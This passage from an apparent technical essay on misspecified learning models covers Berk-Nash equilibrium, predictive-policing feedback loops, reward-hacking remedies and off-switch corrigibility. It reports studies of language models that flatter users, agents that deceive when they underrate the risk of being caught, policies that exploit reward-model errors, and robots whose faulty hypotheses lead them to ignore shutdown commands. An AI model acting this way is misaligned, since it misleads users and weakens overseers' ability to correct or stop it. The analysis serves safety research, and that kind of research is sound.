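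Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, call σ a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- Every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to values of θ that minimize the sum above.

They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

One example in Esponda and Pouzo's survey is a person who overestimates their own ability. Average output is (A + a) · r, where A is ability, a is effort and r is the return to both. The person is certain of a wrong value of A and learns only r. Suppose A is 1, r is 2, the person believes A is 3, and effort costs a²/2. The best effort then equals r, so someone with a correct model would choose an effort of 2 and earn 4 on average (output of 6 minus an effort cost of 2).

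The overconfident person who makes an effort of 2 also produces 6. To explain this with an ability of 3, they need (3 + 2) · r = 6, so they infer that r is 1.2 and reduce their effort to 1.2. Output falls to 4.4, which they explain with an r of about 1.05. The process ends at an effort of 1, where output is 4 and the person infers that r is 1, for which an effort of 1 is optimal. They earn 3.5 instead of the 4 they would earn at an effort of 2. Average output now matches their prediction, so no amount of data at this effort contradicts the model.

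An agent with a correct model can also hold a false belief about an action it never tries. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, and trying the action would correct the belief. The overconfident person, by contrast, has already tried the best level of effort and drawn the wrong conclusion from the result.

A wrong model can still lead to the right choice. Esponda and Pouzo describe workers who face a progressive tax and wrongly believe the marginal rate is constant. Those who mistake the average rate for the marginal rate work too much. But a worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to the tax bills chooses the right effort if income shocks are normally distributed, because the slope of the line equals the expected marginal rate at that effort.

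### Evidence that does not lead to rejection

In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist does receive evidence against its model. It can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that sales are a − b · price plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges.

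If the monopolist always charges 10, the best-fitting line makes 2 look more profitable, and if they always charge 2, it makes 10 look more profitable. In the only equilibrium, they charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believe that a is 40 and b is 3.33. So when they charge 10, they expect to sell 6.7 units but sell only 2, almost five standard deviations fewer. A statistician would reject the model after a few such periods. The monopolist keeps it because no other line in the class fits the whole record better. They still believe that both prices bring in 66.7, although the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20.

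*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) covers behaviour that never settles into an equilibrium by defining a larger set of actions than the equilibrium ones, called rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set in which every action is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within that set. Every action that an agent takes infinitely often is rationalizable. One finds the rationalizable actions by starting with all actions, removing any that are not optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play among the remaining actions, and repeating until no more can be removed. If only one action remains, behaviour converges to it.

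### A model that cannot separate honesty from agreement

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. When a user states a false belief, the language model either flatters the user by agreeing or honestly corrects the mistake. Users approve of flattery with probability p_F and of honesty with probability p_H. The learner's model of approval has a single parameter, θ. It predicts an approval rate of θ for flattery and 1 − θ for honesty, so it cannot represent users who usually approve of both.

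Under this model, an approved flattering answer has probability θ, and so does a rejected honest one. The other two outcomes have probability 1 − θ. If a share q of all interactions has one of the outcomes with probability θ, the average log-likelihood is

q log θ + (1 − q) log(1 − θ),

which is highest at θ = q. If π is the share of flattering answers, the learned belief is therefore

θ* = π p_F + (1 − π)(1 − p_H).

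The learner prefers flattery if θ* is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of flattering answers and 80 percent of honest ones. If π is the share of answers that are flattering, then θ* = 0.2 + 0.4π, which exceeds 0.5 when more than 75 percent of the answers are flattering.

| Share of flattery | Predicted approval of flattery | Predicted approval of honesty | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
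| 0% | 20% | 80% | Honesty |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | Honesty |
| 80% | 52% | 48% | Flattery |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | Flattery |

Both behaviours sustain themselves. A learner that always flatters predicts its own approval rate correctly and expects honesty to do worse. A learner that flatters 80 percent of the time has given honest answers the other 20 percent and won approval for most of them, but it still chooses flattery. A learner that knew the approval rates for both flattery and honesty would choose honesty.

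Xu and colleagues derive four regimes from the formula, apart from the borderline cases in which a rate is exactly 50 percent.

| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | One-parameter model | Both rates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Flattery | Flattery |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Honesty | Honesty |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either one sustains itself | Whichever has the higher rate |
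| Below 50% | Below 50% | Neither sustains itself, so the learner can alternate | Whichever has the higher rate |

Honesty is the only possible outcome for a quarter of all combinations of the two rates, compared with half if the learner knows both rates. Where either behaviour sustains itself, the outcome depends on the starting belief. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) proved that if an equilibrium's action is strictly best under every best-fitting belief, some starting beliefs make that equilibrium almost certain to be the long-run outcome.

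If both approval rates are below 50 percent, each behaviour leads the learner to prefer the other. With rates of 20 percent for flattery and 40 percent for honesty, a learner that always flatters concludes that honesty would win approval 80 percent of the time. After switching to honesty, it concludes that flattery would win approval 60 percent of the time. If it flatters a quarter of the time, θ* is exactly 0.5 and the learner is indifferent between the two, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Xu and colleagues say that no equilibrium exists here, but this is true only of equilibria with a single action.

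The same mathematics can describe hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of flattery and a less polished truth in place of honesty. In both cases, the results depend on the assumption that the two predicted rates add up to 1. If people must choose between a flattering answer and an honest one, the true rates also add up to 1 and the model is correct. The trap therefore requires separate feedback on each answer, such as the thumbs-up signal that contributed to the GPT-4o rollback.

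### Deception and the range of possible beliefs

Xu and colleagues also model an agent that is unsure how likely it is to be caught if it deceives. Successful deception is worth 100 to the agent, getting caught costs 100, and honesty earns a certain 10. Deception has the higher expected value if the risk of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 45%.

The agent's belief about the risk is limited to a fixed range. It learns about the risk only when it deceives, and its belief then moves to the value in that range closest to the true risk. The theorem covers true risks above 45 percent, where honesty is the better choice.

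| Range of possible beliefs | Example | Behaviour in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 45% | 0–10% | Always deceives |
| On both sides of 45% | 10–60% | Honesty can sustain itself, and deception is rationalizable but not an equilibrium |
| Entirely above 45% | 90–100% | Always honest |

An agent that cannot believe the risk is above 10 percent expects to earn at least 80 from each deception. If the true risk is 80 percent, it loses 60 on average. Raising the true risk further does not change its behaviour, because it cannot believe in a higher risk.

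Xu and colleagues write that these results do not depend on whether the true risk lies inside the range, that is, on whether the model is misspecified. This is true for the other two ranges. A range of 10 to 60 percent gives the same result whether the true risk is 50 percent, which is inside the range, or 80 percent, which is outside it. But an agent that always deceives has a range entirely below 45 percent, and the theorem assumes a true risk above 45 percent, so lasting harmful deception of this kind always involves a misspecified model.

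For the middle range, rationalizability gives only an outer limit on behaviour. An agent could keep returning to deception indefinitely only if it forgot the outcomes of earlier attempts, because each attempt would add evidence of the high risk.

### Experiments with six language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the flattery experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed with the claim or corrected it. The model then received a score of 0 or 1, drawn at random according to the approval rate for that choice. They prompted the model to maximize the user's satisfaction score and to check the history for what had earned rewards.

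The researchers tested ten values of each approval rate. For each of the 100 combinations, they ran ten trials of 50 steps with different random seeds. The prompt contained only the ten most recent interactions, and they analyzed the last ten steps of each trial.

The results broadly matched the four regimes in all six models. The median share of flattery was close to zero when only honesty had a high approval rate, and close to 100 percent when only flattery did. The share varied widely between trials when both rates were high. When both were low, the models switched between the two answers more often than in any other regime.

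The deception experiment used the payoffs above and 11 true risks of being caught, between 0 and 100 percent, again with 50 steps, a memory of ten steps and ten seeds. Three system prompts described the agent's beliefs about the risk. The overconfident agent deceived almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught, and the pessimistic agent almost never did, even when there was no risk. The agent whose beliefs covered risks of 10 to 60 percent deceived less as the true risk rose, but often did not stop entirely once it passed 45 percent.

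### Other explanations of the results

The researchers placed beliefs and experience in the prompt rather than training any weights. They relied on earlier theoretical work that interprets learning from a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference. This is a reasonable way to study an agent that adapts during a conversation, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which changes the network's weights and is what the flattery model is meant to explain.

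The prompts may account for most of the result in the deception experiment. The overconfident agent's prompt told it that it estimated the risk at less than 10 percent and rarely changed this belief, "even after failures". The pessimistic agent's prompt made safety its highest priority. A model that just followed these instructions would behave the same way even if it had formed no belief about the risk. The short memory may explain why the agent with the middle range returned to deception, since ten honest steps erase every record of getting caught.

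The flattery results may also have a simpler explanation. A model with no beliefs about users could score each kind of answer by its approvals minus its rejections in the model's history, then choose the kind with the higher score. It would make exactly the same choices as the one-parameter learner, because both choose flattery when approved flattering answers and rejected honest ones together make up more than half of the history. A habit of repeating whatever has been rewarded would therefore look the same as a misspecified model of approval.

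An even cruder rule, repeating an answer after approval and changing it after rejection, reproduces the distinctive pattern of switching. A model that follows this rule switches on 80 percent of steps if both answers are approved 20 percent of the time, on 32 percent if one is approved 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, and on 20 percent if both are approved 80 percent of the time. But the rule does not reproduce the medians near 0 and 100 percent, so the language models probably used more than the latest score.

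The wide variation in the regime with two high rates can also occur without a wrong model. A learner that estimates each rate separately may keep choosing flattery if its initial estimate for honesty is low and it never tries honesty. Xu and colleagues compare their one-parameter learner with an agent that already knows both rates, so the comparison combines the effects of a wrong model and missing data. The wrong model by itself makes occasional experiments ineffective, as in the case with 80 percent flattery.

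The experiments recorded only what the models chose. Asking each model how often users would approve of each answer would test the theory more directly, because under a one-parameter model the two rates must add up to 100 percent. The experiments show that language models can get stuck on the worse of two rewarded answers, but not that a misspecified belief is the reason.

### Predictive policing

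Police departments in several cities have used software such as PredPol to decide where to send patrols. PredPol forecasts crime from past incidents, each of which temporarily raises the forecast for its area, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Residents report some incidents, but officers discover others on patrol, so the forecasts affect the data used for later forecasts. The software treats recorded incidents as a measure of crime and does not account for whether anyone was there to record one.

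*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop with an urn. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the corresponding area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols in A settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the initial numbers of balls in the urn. If past policing left 200 records in A and 100 in B, the long-run share in A will very probably lie between 61 and 72 percent, instead of the correct 50. The initial imbalance persists because patrols keep finding crime in proportion to their own presence, so the model never corrects its estimate.

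If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, where a fair allocation would send 48 percent of patrols to A. The theorem describes the limit, which patrols can approach very slowly. At these rates, if we ignore chance and start the urn with one ball of each colour, A still gets about 22 percent of patrols after the urn has gained a million records from B. With rates this close, an imbalance in the old records may matter more in practice than the runaway process.

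Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to crime rates of 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B, assuming that residents' reports reflect the true rates. A third of the patrols should then go to A.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
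| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 33% |

A 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac is closer to real policing. Ensign and colleagues report that it applied PredPol's method to historical incident data from Oakland and an artificial population of likely drug users. The method's forecasts diverged substantially from the true distribution of drug crime and repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on the long-term fairness of machine learning systems, simulates a similar loop in which officers are more likely to discover incidents near predicted hotspots. It also cites a US National Institute of Justice survey in which more than 70 percent of agencies reported using predictive crime maps.

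These studies are convincing about the mechanism, but they all simulate the discovery of crime, so they do not measure how strong the loop is in a working police department, where commanders may overrule the forecasts and residents report many crimes. Manheim mentions a similar policing loop and suggests that systems trained by self-play are especially prone to such failures. When a faulty model supplies its own feedback, training can reinforce the fault, and he counts this as model insufficiency.

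### Tests for misspecification

A developer can look for faults that the learner never checks for. White's 1982 paper on misspecified models proposed a test that compares two measures of how precisely the data determine a model's parameters. One is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit, with the sign reversed. The other is the average squared slope of the individual observations' log-likelihoods at the same point. If the model is correct, the two agree on average, so a gap too large to be chance means the model is wrong.

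The test needs varied data. Suppose the noise in the overconfident person's output has a variance of 1, as they assume. If effort is always 1, both measures are 16 and the test cannot detect the fault, however much data there is. If effort alternates between 1 and 2, the best fit predicts outputs of 4.49 and 5.61, while the true averages are 4 and 6. The measures are then 20.5 and 24.3, so the test detects the fault given enough data.

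White's test can also miss a fault that is plainly visible in the data. Under Xu and colleagues' one-parameter model, each interaction adds the same amount, either 1/θ² or 1/(1 − θ)², to both measures that the test compares, so they agree for every possible dataset. A simpler check, adding the observed approval rates, would expose the fault: 60 and 80 percent add up to 140, but under the model they must add up to 100. This check works only if the learner has tried both answers and the developer thinks to compare the rates.

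Even a well-chosen test may need a lot of data. An analyst could test the line fitted to x − 0.05x³ between −1 and 1 by checking whether adding a cubic term improves the fit. With the same noise as before and the usual 5 percent significance level, the test would detect the curvature only about a quarter of the time with 300 observations, and would need about 1,840 to detect it 90 percent of the time. With 30,000 observations, it would reject the line almost every time, even though the line is nearly exact over that range. A rejection therefore shows that the model is wrong, but not whether the error matters for a particular use.

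Data from a new region can reveal an important error faster. At x = 2, the line predicts 1.94 and the true value is 1.6. The difference is 3.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a single measurement there is strong evidence against the line. But it cannot distinguish misspecification from a change of regime, and it leaves regions further out untested.

The new data must also measure what the model is meant to capture. Held-out police records would support a forecast that sends all patrols to B, because the next discovered incident would come from B.

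A learner can find a fault that its own predictions don't reveal by comparing its results with those of others. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a population in which each generation fits its models to the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better results become more common. The overconfident person could notice that a colleague with the same ability earns 4 instead of 3.5. This works only if someone else already uses a better model under comparable conditions.

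Deliberate exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that the model rates poorly, supplies the missing outcomes, but how the learner chooses when to explore matters. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. A student's results are actually independent of each other and of the feedback. By chance, bad performances tend to be followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones, so the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. If the instructor praises every above-average result and criticizes the rest, each effect appears to be 0.8 standard deviations. The error remains even though both actions produce plenty of data. Choosing between praise and criticism at random would remove it, because the praised and criticized students would then have the same average initial performance.

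Some actions are too dangerous to try, and some faults are too rare for random exploration to find. The reward model described earlier overrates one worthless answer in 10,000. A developer who inspects random answers needs to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding an overrated one. If the developer instead uses the reward model to select the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers, reading only that answer gives a 63 percent chance of finding an overrated one. Selecting by score can reveal options that the model overrates, but it misses good options that the model underrates because they are never selected.

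## What the remedies can and cannot do

A developer who suspects that a model lacks something can limit how far anyone optimizes against it, fit it differently, combine it with other models or let people overrule it. These remedies address different causes, and most of them do not add the missing factor to the model. Developers have tried two of them, optimization penalties and reward-model ensembles, on language models. The evidence for the other remedies comes from small games, robot arms and mathematics.

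### Penalties and early stopping

The standard way to limit the optimization of a language model is RLHF's KL penalty, which grows with the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base policy. A stronger penalty lowers λ in the earlier formula for the ideal policy. If all rewards lie within a range of width B, no answer can become more than e^(λB) times as likely as before. For B = 4, that limit is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and 55 at λ = 1. A strong penalty therefore keeps the density ratio low, which limits the misspecification amplification that rare errors can cause.

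The penalty does not correct the reward model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, compares the probabilities of two outputs under the ideal policy:

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp(λ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

If the base policy produces both outputs equally often, the reward model alone determines which one the trained policy favours. If it scores the worse output 0.5 higher, the trained policy produces that output 7.4 times as often as the better one at λ = 4, and 1.1 times as often at λ = 0.2. A stronger penalty (a smaller λ) moves the ratio towards 1 but never makes the better output more likely.

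Stopping training early has a similar effect. In experiments with gold reward models, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no higher gold reward than stopping training at the same divergence.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines when to stop increasing n in best-of-n sampling. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n sampling makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Suppose the true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰, which rises until u is about 0.95 and then falls to zero at u = 1.

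| Answers to choose from | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

It is best to stop at 10 answers. Someone who knew the true reward could do better by looking for answers near the 95th percentile, which are worth about 0.945. Early stopping prevents the later decline but does not reach that value.

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the stopping point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, so someone must measure the true reward at least occasionally. HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. With a true reward of 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, the average peaks at n = 2, falls until n is about 100 and later rises above the first peak. For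 best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct limit in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. MIRI, the AI safety institute where she worked, illustrated the problem in its announcement *New paper* (2015) using the example of an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

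A q-quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those people take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that uses only actions from the base distribution.

A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. For every cost c that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

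E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[c under the base distribution].

A quantilizer limits average hidden damage even if nobody knows how large that damage is. If ordinary trades cause $100 of hidden damage on average, a 1 percent quantilizer causes at most $10,000 on average.

The table applies this to the earlier reward model that gives a score of 10 to one answer in 10,000, although that answer is worthless. Every other answer receives its true reward, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

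| q | Chance of picking a flawed answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.06 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 1.98 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

These averages do not depend on how many answers the quantilizer examines. If about ten of 100,000 answers are flawed, a maximizer almost certainly picks one of them. A 1 percent quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring answers, so it still picks a flawed one only about 1 percent of the time. But the right q depends on how common flawed answers are, which the developer may not know.

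*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization in her setting. An adversary would attach all the hidden cost to the action whose probability the agent had raised most, so the agent does best by raising the probabilities of all the selected actions by the same factor.

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the hidden part of the reward has an upper limit and is not too bad on average in the demonstrations. Carey shows that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

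The bound also weakens over a sequence of decisions. An agent that quantilizes six decisions separately with q = 10 percent can make a particular plan a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 10, but the agent then has to compare whole plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using 380 to 3,835 demonstrations for each. The agents received a faulty reward, such as how far a hopping robot leaned forward instead of how far it travelled. Quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 1 percent, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The pinball game was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Small networks and imperfect imitation may explain the mismatch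 with the theory, and the tests are weak evidence about large models.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A quantilizer limits the density ratio of every action, whereas a KL penalty depends on the average logarithm of the ratio. A policy can therefore make a very rare answer many times more likely with only a small increase in the penalty, as long as the answer remains rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can make the penalty ineffective if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

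Their construction raises the probability of a score above t to c/t and leaves the relative frequencies within each group unchanged. Such scores add at least c to the average, since each is worth at least t. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / p(t)],

where p(t) is the base policy's probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero. The table uses c = 10 and compares a power law, p(t) = t⁻³, with an exponential tail, p(t) = e⁻ᵗ.

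| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence, power law | Divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the power-law case, the average score rises by about 15 while the divergence almost vanishes. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average. The policy therefore scores much higher on the reward model but is hardly better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

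Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the average true reward without limit. The result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has mean zero everywhere, but its variance is 4 where the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Selecting ever higher scores then leaves the average true reward close to 1, although they give the limit as 0. An insufficient model's errors usually depend on the option, so light tails alone do not make it safe to optimize.

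To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have required 13.35 units of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore appear light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

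The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training produces them. A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure, because no rare answer can then raise the average much. But limiting the reward can introduce a new error. For example, if a trading agent's recorded profits and losses stop at a fixed amount, it receives the same reward for every loss beyond that amount, however large the crash.

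### Penalizing the density ratio

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also argue that a KL penalty is too weak, and replace it with the chi-squared divergence in a one-line change to DPO. This divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. Because it uses the ratio itself rather than its logarithm, it penalizes rare answers with huge ratios far more than KL does. For the three power-law policies in the table, the average ratio rises from about 100,000 to 10 million and then a billion, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

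The average ratio also limits how wrong the reward model can be on the new policy's answers. If the reward model's root mean square error on the base policy's answers is e and the average density ratio is C, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average error on the new policy's answers is at most e√C. Penalizing the ratio therefore penalizes this upper bound on the error.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that some loss is unavoidable. They consider any method that samples answers from a base policy and sees only their probabilities and reward-model scores. For every such method and every achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which some policy with an average ratio of at most C does better by at least

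¼ · e√C.

With e = 0.1 and C = 100, the limit is 0.25. More computing power does not lower it, because a different true reward would fit the same scores equally well. Lowering it requires a better reward model or a base policy that gives good answers more often.

The paper's own method samples answers in a way that imposes a chi-squared penalty, and it matches the limit up to a constant factor. In tests of several language models on grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the new method levelled off. This is good evidence that a better penalty can prevent the decline on language models, but such a penalty cannot raise performance above the level that the reward model's errors allow.

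### Disagreement-based regression

The penalties take the learned model as given. Amortila and colleagues instead change how the learner picks a member of the class, to avoid members whose errors are concentrated in a small region. Amortila and colleagues compare each candidate f with every rival g, but only on inputs where the two differ by at least a threshold τ. The learner picks the f that minimizes

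max over g of (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²],

where W(x) is 1 if |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, least squares chose a function that was wrong only for x up to 0.01 over a constant function that was off by 0.01 everywhere. The filter W corrects this choice. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.03, it excludes the 99 percent of the data where x is above 0.01, because the two functions differ there by only 0.01. On the remaining inputs, the constant function has a squared error of 0.0001 and the other function has 0.0098, so the learner chooses the constant function.

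The learner does not know which member is accurate, so it compares f with all of them. Wherever f differs from the accurate member by at least 2ε, the accurate member is at least as close to the truth, so comparing the two on those inputs cannot favour f in the long run. Where they differ by less than 3ε, f is within 4ε of the truth, so ignoring those inputs does little harm.

With τ = 3ε, the mean squared error in use is at most

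17ε² + a constant times C log(N/δ) / n,

where C is again the largest density ratio, and N and δ are as in the bound for least squares. With unlimited data, least squares has the limit Cε². For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit falls from 0.01 to 0.0017, but for C below 17 the new guarantee is weaker than the old one.

The method is hard to use in practice because it must search over pairs of functions. A class of a million functions has about 500 billion pairs, and the class of functions a neural network can represent is far larger. The filter also switches abruptly between 0 and 1, which makes the usual gradient methods hard to apply. Amortila and colleagues write that the method does not appear computationally tractable.

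The guarantee for disagreement-based regression also requires the class to contain a model that is nearly right everywhere. No straight line comes within 1.56 of x − 0.05x³ at every point between −5 and 5, so even with data from the whole range, the guarantee would allow a typical error of 6.4. Disagreement-based regression prevents a poor choice of model only when the class contains a good one.

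### Ensembles and shared errors

Each reward model in an ensemble scores every answer. A cautious developer can optimize the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Both methods treat disagreement as a sign of error.

Taking the lowest of several models' predictions works for estimation error. If five analysts each fit a cubic to their own 300 observations between −1 and 1, their highest and lowest predictions for x = 5 differ by about 11 on average, which is a clear warning. If they fit straight lines, the predictions differ by about 0.12, but the lowest is around 4.79 and the true value is −1.25. The lines agree because they come from the same class and the same kind of data, so taking the lowest prediction hardly reduces the error.

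Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models greatly reduced overoptimization in a language model experiment with a gold reward model. *Helping or Herding?*, published the same year by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, compares two kinds of ensemble. The members of one differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, while the members of the other also differed in the seed for pretraining. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and the more varied kind worked best. But neither stopped reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

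Combining models trained with different seeds reduces the errors that vary between training runs, as D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification would suggest. The models still share the same output format, raters and comparisons. If the raters preferred confident answers to careful ones, every Bradley-Terry model in an ensemble trained on their votes will score a confident answer above a careful one.

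*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also penalizes uncertain answers. In best-of-n sampling, it lowers the reward estimates for these answers instead of keeping the sampled distribution close to the base policy. It tests this method on mathematics and reasoning problems. Such a penalty can help with answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, but a shared error on answers similar to that data may not raise any measure of uncertainty.

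### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

People can supply evidence that neither the model nor its copies contain. But a robot that learns from their corrections may still learn the wrong lesson if it lacks the relevant hypothesis. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, the robot estimates how well its hypotheses explain each correction. If none explains it well, the robot learns little from it.

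Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the cup sideways, away from the laptop. The push also lifts the cup slightly. The robot has only two hypotheses, that the person wants the cup higher or that the person wants it lower, and neither involves the laptop. If the person wants the cup higher, a push up is worth 1, a push sideways 0.2 and a push down −1. If the person wants it lower, these values change sign. The robot starts with equal odds on the two hypotheses and models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 3. After three sideways pushes, it assigns a 97 percent probability to the hypothesis that the person wants the cup higher.

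The robot can also consider β = 0, which means that its hypotheses explain nothing about the pushes. If it starts with both values of β equally likely, it gives β = 0 a probability of 99 percent after the same three pushes. Its belief that the person wants the cup higher stays at about 50 percent.

Bobu and colleagues tested this approach with people who pushed a robot arm by hand, and in 2020 they extended it to full demonstrations. The approach prevents a wrong inference, but it does not teach the robot to avoid the laptop. It also cannot distinguish a clumsy person from a missing hypothesis, since both lower β. Bobu and colleagues later had the robot ask for demonstrations of the missing feature, which provide the information it needs.

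Some missing hypotheses don't lower the estimate of β. The person who always chose A because they had never heard of B behaved just as a highly rational person with a strong preference for A would, so the estimate stays high and the robot confidently learns the wrong preference.

### Whether an uncertain agent accepts correction

A stronger form of deference lets people switch the agent off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in "The Off-Switch Game" that uncertainty about the goal gives an agent a reason to allow this. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who knows the action's value and will stop it only if it is bad is worth 6 on average, so the agent does better by letting the person switch it off.

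Smitha Milli and colleagues examined the limits of this argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). People sometimes give orders that work against their own preferences, so a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that always obeys. But this advantage depends on the robot's model. In their simulations, robots did worse when their models lacked features that mattered to the person, and missing features did more harm than unnecessary ones. They concluded that robots should look for signs of misspecification and err on the side of obedience.

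Ryan Carey is more pessimistic in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a formal game in which a robot helps a person whose goal it has to infer. Carey gives cases in which an error in the robot's set of possible reward functions removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, suppose the robot considers only values of 10 and 2, while the true value is −10. The command may persuade it that the value is 2, but acting still looks better than stopping. More commands do not help, because acting is the better choice under both values.

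The two papers agree that misspecification can make an agent disobey when it should obey, but they differ on how much a designer can expect from better inference. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified component working correctly, rather than on the whole set of hypotheses being right.

Carey's point is stronger for shutdown commands. If no hypothesis explains repeated commands to stop, a robot that estimates β will conclude that the person's commands carry little information. Learning less is sensible when the person pushes on a cup, but it would be dangerous when the person gives a shutdown command. The designer has to add a rule that makes the robot obey commands it cannot explain. That rule fits Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards obedience, but it does not follow from the robot's estimate of what the person wants. Both papers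 use small formal models, so they show what can go wrong in principle but not how a large language model would behave.

### Planning for a truth outside the class

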